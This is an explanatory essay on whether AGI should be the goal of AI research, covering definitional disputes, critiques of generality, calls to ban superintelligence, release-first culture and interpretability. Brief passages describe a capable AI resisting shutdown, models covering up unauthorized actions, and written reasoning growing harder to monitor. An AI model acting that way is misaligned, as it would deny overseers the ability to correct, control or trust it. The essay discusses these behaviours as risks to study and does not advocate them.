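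Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and suggested the term AGI for Goertzel's book, uses a lower bar than Hassabis. His "Minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, and it doesn't have to match Einstein. Almost three months after Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era, Legg was still unsure that even this version would arrive before 2028. On 25 November, he put the chance at more than half, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

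## Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

Some critics of AGI think the idea is too vague to guide research. Others find it clear enough, but think nobody should build such a system until people know how to control it. Progress in 2026 has strengthened the complaint about vagueness, because the best systems now meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. It has also weakened the claim that a general system can't compete with specialists, but has done much less to address the worry about control.

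### Six traps for researchers

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen other researchers describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. They say that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, but don't claim that AGI created them.

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and assume they share a goal. Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, although both were discussing the same sentence. Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definitions. Only the family based on task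 performance supported the claim on the evidence of 2024 and 2025. Three others did not, and the economic family could not be used to judge it without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreement over what a word means is harmful when nobody notices it. Open disagreement can be useful, because arguing over contested words such as "privacy" and "fairness" can reveal conflicting values.

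The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a good reply in June 2026, comparing AGI to the Bay Area as a destination for someone in Los Angeles, because its edges are vague but the direction is clear. This was surely right for most of the history of AI. Someone building spam filters in 2005 did not need an exact definition of AGI to know that getting closer to it meant handling more kinds of task.

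Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, thinks AI has advanced far enough that labs need a more precise goal than AGI. Better long-term memory and cheaper office work both count as progress towards AGI under some definitions, so the term doesn't help a lab choose between them. Toner would rather name a specific milestone and explain why it matters. Examples are AI that fully automates AI research, which might then speed up enormously, and AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips.

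The second trap, "supercharging bad science", follows from the vagueness, since almost any result can count as progress towards a poorly defined goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this is what the word means in people. Another bad habit is to present exploratory work as a test of a hypothesis. If a researcher tries thirty changes to a model, keeps the one that helped and writes as if that had been the hypothesis from the start, the result looks much stronger than it is.

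Research on AGI can be ordinary good science when it makes predictions that can clearly fail. For example, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines in its games, and GPT-6 Astra proved it wrong.

"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. The paper's example is universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's formula for the reward an agent can collect across all environments. A clearer example is the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which hearing and mathematics are each worth ten points. No experiment could show whether that weighting is right. Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that they were defining a property, not telling anyone to maximize it, but a lab that adopts such a definition as its goal can't make that defense.

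In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that lacks enough merit of its own. The name recalls the "hardware lottery", the theory that deep learning took off in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's economic definition in this category, along with the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. They are wary even of Chollet's ARC tests, because a high score attracts publicity whether or not the system is useful. Astra's launch partly supports their concern, since early reports compared its 99.9 percent score with one that the older model had achieved using a different harness.

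"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Suppose a company sells one assistant for every purpose and leaves a hospital to find out whether it can safely sort emergency patients. The company has avoided deciding what its product is for, and the hospital or its patients will bear the consequences. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to the variety of data, and criticizes most researchers for never saying which they mean.

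The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that a small group sets goals for everyone else. OpenAI's public mission was to benefit all of humanity, while OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in private to define AGI by $100 billion in profits. Exclusion also affects other disciplines, such as psychology, and universities that can't afford the computing power companies use.

The paper's weak point is its claim that AGI makes all this worse, because several of its examples come from narrow systems. One is photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after it became known. It's a powerful example of what can happen when the people affected have no say in the design, but nobody built that software as a step towards AGI. Dropping the goal would probably leave most of the traps in place.

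Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They reject the view that a better definition could make AGI a good goal, because people tend to value AGI for being a single goal that unites the field, and because they think no careful definition can now undo the hype attached to the word. They do grant that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps and that they can't rule out further improvement.

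If researchers must have one overarching goal, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already promises something very close to it. The paper's recommendation to be specific is much better than its substitute for AGI.

### Can anyone test a system meant to do everything?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a system without a defined scope is unsafe because "one cannot design appropriate tests" for what people should and shouldn't use it for, as Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers normally start with a purpose and operating conditions, so they can test a bridge for a certain load and range of winds and then post a weight limit. A machine meant for any task in any environment has no defined conditions under which to test it.

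The difference is partly one of size. A program that sorts patients by twenty yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, and a computer could check them all. A chatbot that accepts any text has more possible inputs than anyone could check. Testers must take a sample, and they can't choose a good one without knowing how people will use the chatbot.

People are general too, though, and they can still be certified for particular jobs. Medical schools examine students on a sample of cases, hospitals supervise new doctors for years, and the licence covers only medicine. A hospital could test a general AI model for one job in the same way.

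This reply only partly works. We can learn a lot about a person from an exam because human abilities tend to go together, but an AI model that answers hard questions may still fail an easy one. Even the best models did noticeably worse on Google's easy questions when they had to be right every time. A sample of good answers is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor.

Testers can also check a system for a particular danger instead of approving it for a particular use. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommends careful evaluation of this kind in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He argues that because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system could already be dangerous in one respect while still weak in others, so people shouldn't wait for an AGI moment before they worry.

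Gebru and Torres are right that no set of tests can show a general system to be safe for every purpose, and nothing achieved in 2026 changes that. But it doesn't follow that nobody should build one. An ordinary computer has no defined purpose either, and regulators approve the software in a pacemaker without approving everything else a computer might run. Unlike an ordinary computer program, though, an AI agent may choose steps that neither its developer nor its owner thought of, so a company can leave less of the testing to its customers as it lets its system do more on its own.

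### The dispute over where the goal came from

Gebru and Torres also ask why anyone would want a system with no defined purpose. They blame a group of seven overlapping ideologies that they call TESCREAL, after the initials:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism, an early organized form of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us.
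- Cosmism, which looks forward to settling space and remaking the universe.
- Rationalism, a community that tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to work out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

According to Gebru and Torres, the whole group descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, because twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. They say these communities still share the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ and some of their prejudices. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru describes reading the first book on AGI and discovering that Ben Goertzel, one of its editors, had also written a cosmist manifesto. She also points to funding, such as the hundreds of millions of dollars Anthropic received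 from effective altruists.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Their argument will baffle an outsider who doesn't know they share these assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expected AI to threaten human survival within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

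The historical links are real, but they can't show that AGI is a bad goal. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and that is no reason to stop using it. Ideology also seems unnecessary to explain the race to build AGI. Microsoft and Nvidia don't need beliefs about humanity's future in space to want a product that could do most paid work.

Gebru and Torres's more useful charge is that companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to escape responsibility for present harms, as described in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. One can check this charge against what a company does, without knowing what its founders believe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that people who fear extinction from AI help to sell it, as its boosters do, because both groups describe it as supremely capable.

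### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI would be a poor target even if everyone agreed on a definition. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone on the Manhattan Project could tell whether the bomb worked, and it changed world politics at once. They argue that AGI would be hard to recognize and would have no immediate effect.

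They reason that a new technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies must first develop useful products, train their staff and reorganize the work, and governments must settle the legal questions. Electricity and computing took decades to spread for these reasons. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year, and was remarkable mainly because the growth lasted so long.

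For the same reason, they think no laboratory can test whether an AI meets the Charter's definition. An AI's ability to outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and they expect society won't.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction about danger, between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what people allow it to do. They criticize Amodei's account of "powerful AI" for mixing abilities, such as proving theorems, with permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. They expect most businesses to withhold such permissions even as the abilities improve, because unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes.

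They therefore predicted that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. The prediction got a fair test in September 2026, when Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era. It largely held. No contract depended on such a declaration any longer, and interest rates barely moved.

Defenders of the goal can reply that naming it early gives society time to prepare. Slow adoption makes this reply stronger, if anything, because schools and tax systems change slowly too. People also can't object to a goal they haven't heard of, so the labs' openness about AGI has helped their opponents organize. But specific forecasts are more useful here as well. A school can't do much with the news that AGI is coming, but it can plan for software that does all the homework or for a collapse in demand for junior accountants.

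The larger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that some uses of AI can have major effects without being widely adopted. An AI lab that develops a better coding model can immediately use it to help build the next model. In mathematics, the proofs of 2026 count as soon as someone has checked them, even if most mathematicians go on working as before. Criminals can also use AI before the rest of the economy adopts it. Their estimate of "decades" may well be right for hospitals and building sites, but the gravest fears about AGI concern AI research and misuse, where adoption can be quick.

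They concede some of this, writing that self-improving AI might speed up progress without limit and that they want early warning systems in case it does. They also argue, and this still looks right, that declaring AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could meet most definitions and still be nowhere near improving itself.

### Would specialists be a better goal?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for AGI. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, is a co-author. The proposed goal is AI that can learn to surpass people at anything people do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. The paper would measure this AI by how fast it learns.

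Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They say evolution fitted people for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, and people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these. Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis wants a machine with the full range of human abilities, and that goal stays the same whether or not the range is called general.

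Their mathematical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best at every problem. For example, four coin tosses can turn out in 16 ways. Any rule for guessing the fourth toss from the first three will be right in exactly 8 of them, because each sequence of three can be followed by either heads or tails. If all 16 are equally likely, every rule is as good as any other. Blake Richards made the same case against AGI on a podcast, as *Response to Blake Richards* recounts.

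The theorem proves less than it seems to, because it covers every conceivable world, including those with no pattern, while the labs only need their systems to work in this one. Real data are full of regularities, so a method that looks for simple patterns can do well at a huge variety of tasks.

The practical argument for specialized AI is better. Time and computing power are limited, and a model that learns several tasks at once may do worse at each if the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a single AI could predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two specialized systems could.

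Defenders of generality cite "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make use of more computing power have tended to beat those that depend on experts' knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but reply that a system can specialize in a field without relying on experts' knowledge of it. A system might need no human knowledge of proteins and still benefit from studying only proteins.

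The evidence from 2026 mostly favours general models. The paper that settled the invariant subspace problem carries the name of Claude, a general assistant that people also use for everyday tasks such as writing emails. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra with OpenAI's adapter scored well above the specially built system that won the competition. The conditions were different, so the comparison wasn't fair, but the result would be surprising if generality were a serious handicap. Goldfeder and colleagues could argue that a large model contains specialized parts and sends each question to the right one, but even if it does, that is no reason to stop building general systems.

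They also argue that language models' errors grow exponentially with the length of the answer, but this argument has held up poorly. Such growth would make very long tasks hopeless if mistakes couldn't be corrected. AI agents can check and correct their work, which is how they completed Axiom Math's enormous proof.

The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose isn't very specialized. An AI that could learn to beat people at everything they do would be general in the ordinary sense, and more capable than most definitions of AGI require. They also leave open what counts as a "useful" task, so the argument about values remains unresolved. Gebru and Torres give the best reason to prefer specialized systems, which is that a system with a single job is much easier to test.

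### Should anyone build it before they can control it?

Many people who oppose superintelligence also want specialized tools for curing diseases or improving energy supplies. They oppose superintelligence because they are afraid of what will happen if a general system succeeds, not because they think such systems will fail.

Their concern is AI that combines generality, autonomy and better-than-human ability at nearly all thinking. A chess program is superhuman but can only play chess. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but if it only answers questions, people decide what to do with the answers. A system with all three properties could pursue a goal by many routes and anticipate its supervisors' attempts to stop it. If its goal differed from theirs, it would also have a reason to prevent them from switching it off.

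On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

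The institute also published a poll of Americans, described in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). A clear majority, 64 percent, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the present unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 64 percent figure is the relevant one, because someone can want regulation without opposing superintelligence.

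Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ball's complaint that any actual policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball also argues that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe without building it, so a ban would need some approved institution to build it, perhaps with a worldwide monopoly.

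Ball has found a real gap, because scientists might never agree in advance, and the prohibition would then be permanent. This makes it hard to accept the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the statement, which he signed, as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures, of the kind governments ask of other dangerous industries. But there is reason for more caution if the only way to learn whether a system is controllable is to build it, and losing control could be permanent. Researchers can also learn a good deal from weaker systems first.

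The definition of superintelligence also needs to be more precise. Hardin describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while Mowshowitz quotes the letter as requiring "essentially all". A regulator would need to know which threshold applies and how to count the tasks.

Regulators could avoid this problem by targeting things that are easier to measure. Keep the Future Human, an online proposal, would limit how much computation developers may use. A regulator could lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient, or raise it if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety. The proposal would also treat building and running highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, so developers would be liable for any harm even if they had been careful. A victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible. Liability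 gives companies a strong reason to avoid ordinary disasters, but it can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so the limit on computation would have to prevent that.

In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, a critic predicts that a Western ban would move the research to China, to secret programmes in countries such as North Korea, and to criminals. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to an international agreement, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, which are harder to hide than research notes. Mowshowitz answers that building superintelligence under intense competition, with the present level of understanding, would be insane. He could be right even if Ball is right that nobody has yet designed a workable ban.

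Better performance doesn't settle this argument in the labs' favour, because a model that proves a famous theorem demonstrates the very capability that worries the signatories. Altman and Brockman evidently think some of the worry is justified, since in November 2026 they proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people.

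## Why is "move fast and break things" said to be unfit for AI?

Critics of "move fast and break things" argue that releasing a product first and repairing it later makes sense only if the repair can come in time, and with advanced AI it may not. Someone can make this objection and still want AGI. The argument assumes that AI is different from the software Facebook was writing when it adopted the motto, but it doesn't depend on any definition of AGI.

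### Hassabis and the signatories of the pause letter

"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Demis Hassabis told TIME in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could badly damage human civilization, and he compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". People who don't know that a material is dangerous may not handle it carefully. Hassabis added that the public are the guinea pigs.

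In Toronto in October 2023, Hassabis suggested that developers use the scientific method instead of breaking things "and then fixing them afterwards", according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023). In 2025 he told Perrigo that researchers should measure the risks and deal with them ahead of time, as far as they can foresee them.

Hassabis had a rival in OpenAI, which was more willing than DeepMind to let the public use its tools, but many people without a competing product agreed with him. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the statement against superintelligence, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received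 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Nearly all of the signatories thought "move fast and break things" was an unsafe culture in which to develop powerful AI, though hardly any expected a pause and most did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the motto the worst thing he had ever heard. "Imagine if we said that in the railway business," he said. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), pointed out that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't just build one and let the public try it.

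Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Everyone they surveyed had signed a letter calling for caution, and only about a quarter of their emails led to a contribution. Their study therefore can't show how common this view is among AI experts, though it does show that a person can reject the motto without expecting AI to end the world.

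### Five conditions for release and repair

None of these critics set out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together like this:

1. Releasing first and repairing later works when the harm is small, people notice it quickly, they can undo it, those who suffer it accepted the risk, and engineers understand the product well enough to fix it.
2. When one of these conditions fails badly, or several fail together, developers should look for the dangers before release.
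3. Advanced AI breaks several of the conditions, some of them badly.
4. Its developers should therefore not rely on repairing it after release.

Facebook's weekly releases met the conditions fairly well because the company tested each one on 1 percent of users and could switch off a faulty feature.

Most AI mistakes are small, such as a chatbot giving the wrong oven temperature. Critics are more worried about the worst mistakes and about misuse. Hassabis told Perrigo that people could take a system built to find cures and use it to find toxins. A fault in a popular model also affects everyone who uses it. If a million people each have one conversation a day with a model, and it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, that is 100 cases a day.

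Harm from AI can also be hard to notice. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that an innovation's benefits tend to reach particular people immediately, while its harms are often delayed and spread across society. An AI tutor might raise pupils' marks this year but leave them worse at checking their own work, and teachers could take years to notice. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president who had not signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that his team was excited to release an early open-source facial recognition system in 2015. Nobody had thought of governments using it to harm citizens. AI agents may also hide what they have done. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

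Whether people can undo the harm depends partly on how a company releases its model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody may have a copy, and the company can't get them all back. Publishing research carries the same risk. In early 2022, DeepMind published a method for getting more capable models out of the same amount of computing. Its ethics board had discussed the danger that less scrupulous firms would use the method, but DeepMind went ahead, partly because, as Hassabis told TIME, "we weren't the only people to know". He may have been right, but DeepMind could not have taken the paper back if he was wrong.

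Many of the people AI puts at risk never accepted that risk. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa who signed the letter, worried about criminals who clone someone's voice to fake a kidnapping. The family they call may never have used an AI product. Hassabis thinks the people a technology affects should have a say in how companies deploy it, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). The reasonable version of this demand is for public rules that somebody enforces, since requiring everyone's consent would stop almost everything. Nobody asks every pedestrian before approving a new car, but pedestrians do have traffic laws, safety standards and courts.

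The last condition is that engineers know how to fix the fault. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty line and correct it, but a neural network has no such line. Its developers can train it to stop giving a certain answer, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous material, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

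The five conditions are not equally important. The case against releasing first is by far the strongest when a harm is both very large and permanent. Permanent harm alone can be acceptable, as when patients take medicines with permanent side effects because they have agreed to the risk and the disease is worse. It can also be minor, as when a chatbot gives away the end of a film.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

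Harm can also become hard to undo because people come to depend on the technology that causes it. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and workers rely on it and resist change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of cars: "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first," and cleaned them up afterwards.

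Suppose a hospital hands its record-keeping to an AI system and lays off the clerks who did it. Three years later, someone discovers that the system sometimes merges the records of patients with similar names. The supplier can switch the system off in a minute, but the hospital can't operate without it.

Collingridge only partly supports the critics. He wanted people to make decisions they could later reverse or correct, and did not think better prediction was the answer. For the hospital, this would mean keeping a few trained clerks and a second copy of the records, which costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong. His advice allows the hospital to try the system without knowing everything about it in advance, but not to adopt it so quickly that it can't reverse the decision.

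The dilemma is also less hopeless than it sounds because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can act before people fall ill. The article puts AI in a harder category, along with synthetic biology, because AI is a loose collection of abilities whose effects depend on how people use them. That seems right for AI as a whole, but for some specific dangers, such as help with making a known poison, experts already know what to look for.

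### When there is only one try

Software developers normally release something, see what goes well or badly, and revise it. Rosman told Struckman and Kupiec that with AI there is a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right", and he thought this possibility raised the stakes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the general case two decades earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even world wars by living through them and changing their behaviour. With existential risks, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors," so people have to foresee them and accept the burden of preventing them.

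Moving fast can be a good policy when failures are repairable, but one irreversible danger can change the calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gains 5 units from every release, and that one release in 100 fails and costs 100 units to repair. Failures then cost an average of 1 unit per release (0.01 × 100), leaving a profit of 4. Over 500 releases, the company can expect about five failures and a total profit of 2,000. A company that tested until nothing ever broke might earn less.

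Now suppose each release also has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. That is a tenth of the chance of a repairable failure, and it is easy to ignore for any one release. Over 500 releases, however, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If a disaster costs 4,000, the average cost is 4 per release, which cancels the entire profit. If a disaster kills everyone, no later profit can make up for it.

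The company would learn little from a good record. If 100 companies followed this policy, about 61 would finish all 500 releases without a disaster and could sincerely cite their records as proof that the method was safe.

These figures assume that the risk is the same for every release, which is unlikely. If the company learned enough from each release to cut the risk of the next one by 1 percent, the chance of disaster over 500 releases would fall from 39 percent to about 9 percent. If more powerful products instead made the risk grow by just 0.2 percent with each release, the chance of disaster would rise to about 58 percent. The chance of disaster therefore depends heavily on whether developers learn about dangers faster than they create new ones.

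Hassabis told Perrigo that experts disagree so much about the risk from AI because they don't yet know enough to quantify it. James Koppel, another signatory, argued that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. But people can imagine a remote chance of disaster from almost anything. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and a few experts later feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Bostrom counts the bomb as an existential risk at the time, even though we now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere, because people have to decide using the knowledge they have. That is fair, but somebody still has to judge which fears justify stopping work, and the one-shot argument doesn't help with that.

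Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, denies that the danger is real. He thinks people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate humanity, and that they can recover from the mistakes they make as technology advances. History so far fits his view, but it could hardly do otherwise, since nobody would be left to discuss humanity's extinction.

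### How well do researchers understand AI models?

According to Struckman and Kupiec, Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, then a senior AI researcher, in 2023 whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was acting on them. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." In late 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its researchers publish work on the insides of models, still included the statement that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Research in 2026 makes this seem too pessimistic, but the best models are still poorly understood in the ways that matter most for safety.

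A language model contains a huge number of simple units called neurons, each of which responds to some inputs and influences the output. For years, most researchers thought that a typical neuron mixed unrelated ideas because the network had more ideas to store than neurons. They therefore trained a second network to separate these ideas into features. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations of a model based on its original neurons were as compact as those based on features.

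Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Long a pessimist, he now argues that researchers can understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers, though he calls this a working hypothesis. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he concluded that a famous neuron in an early image model detects a V shape common to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron's response to both had seemed to prove that neurons were a jumble.

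Some careful tests support part of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that they could usually describe a neuron briefly and predict when it would respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron responded to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and added the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated ideas at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

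But understanding single neurons isn't the same as understanding a model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested how many neurons a model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged on each piece of text. Across 23 open models, bigger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron is easier to understand than people thought, each new generation of models has more of them to understand.

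Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that outsiders can't tell whether these techniques work on the labs' own models, whose designs are secret. It also recalls that researchers wanted to understand models partly to anticipate what they would do in unfamiliar situations. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of the top models. It is unclear how to measure that percentage, but Hilton is surely right that most of the work remains.

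A simpler way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey, whose team studies the insides of Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to fully explain how models work towards catching and investigating bad behaviour now. This is sensible if the problems are already appearing, but it also suggests that the team doesn't expect a full explanation in time to help.

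Defenders of quick release can reply that people often use things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could rely on it because so many patients had taken it and the drug stayed the same. An AI lab may replace its best model within months, so experience with the old one is a much weaker guide to the new one.

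The premise that AI is "poorly understood" therefore still holds, though less completely than in 2023. Researchers can now sometimes find out why a model did something, which makes some faults easier to fix. They still can't inspect a new model and say with confidence what it will never do, which they would need to do to rule out a disaster before release.

### Wildavsky's reply

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demands for safety in advance could make people less safe. Wildavsky (1979) defended this view in *Trial Without Error* just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when it was especially unpopular. He argued that no one can guarantee that something new will be harmless before it is allowed. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, and if people may only do things whose results they already know, they can never do anything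 new.

Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test, which weakens Winfield's comparison with railways. Railway companies are cautious now, but they learned some of that caution from crashes. Phillip Isola of MIT, a critic of the motto, signed the pause letter and thought the speed of AI development was wrong for the present time, but he conceded that "it's very hard to anticipate [consequences] before they arrive".

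A company that studies a chatbot for a year before releasing it may prepare for the wrong problems. Its testers might spend months making sure that it won't explain how to pick a lock, and overlook the lonely user who talks to it for nine hours a day. Releasing the chatbot to a few thousand people could reveal this problem within weeks. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) applies Wildavsky's reasoning to AI and concludes that safety "has to be searched for" and that AI progress can't be separated from AI safety. This is partly right, because researchers need a capable model to study how one misbehaves, but they can study it in a laboratory without releasing it to the public.

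Wildavsky's second argument is that waiting also harms people. He quoted the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had written in 1968 that "inaction is also action". In Wildavsky's example, refusing one source of energy means using another, and a more expensive one harms the poor most. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he similarly argued that banning a chemical with a long record and a very small known danger may lead people to replace it with one that nobody knows much about.

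The history of nuclear power supports him on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that the Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. A country that gave up nuclear power out of caution and burned coal instead may well have lost lives.

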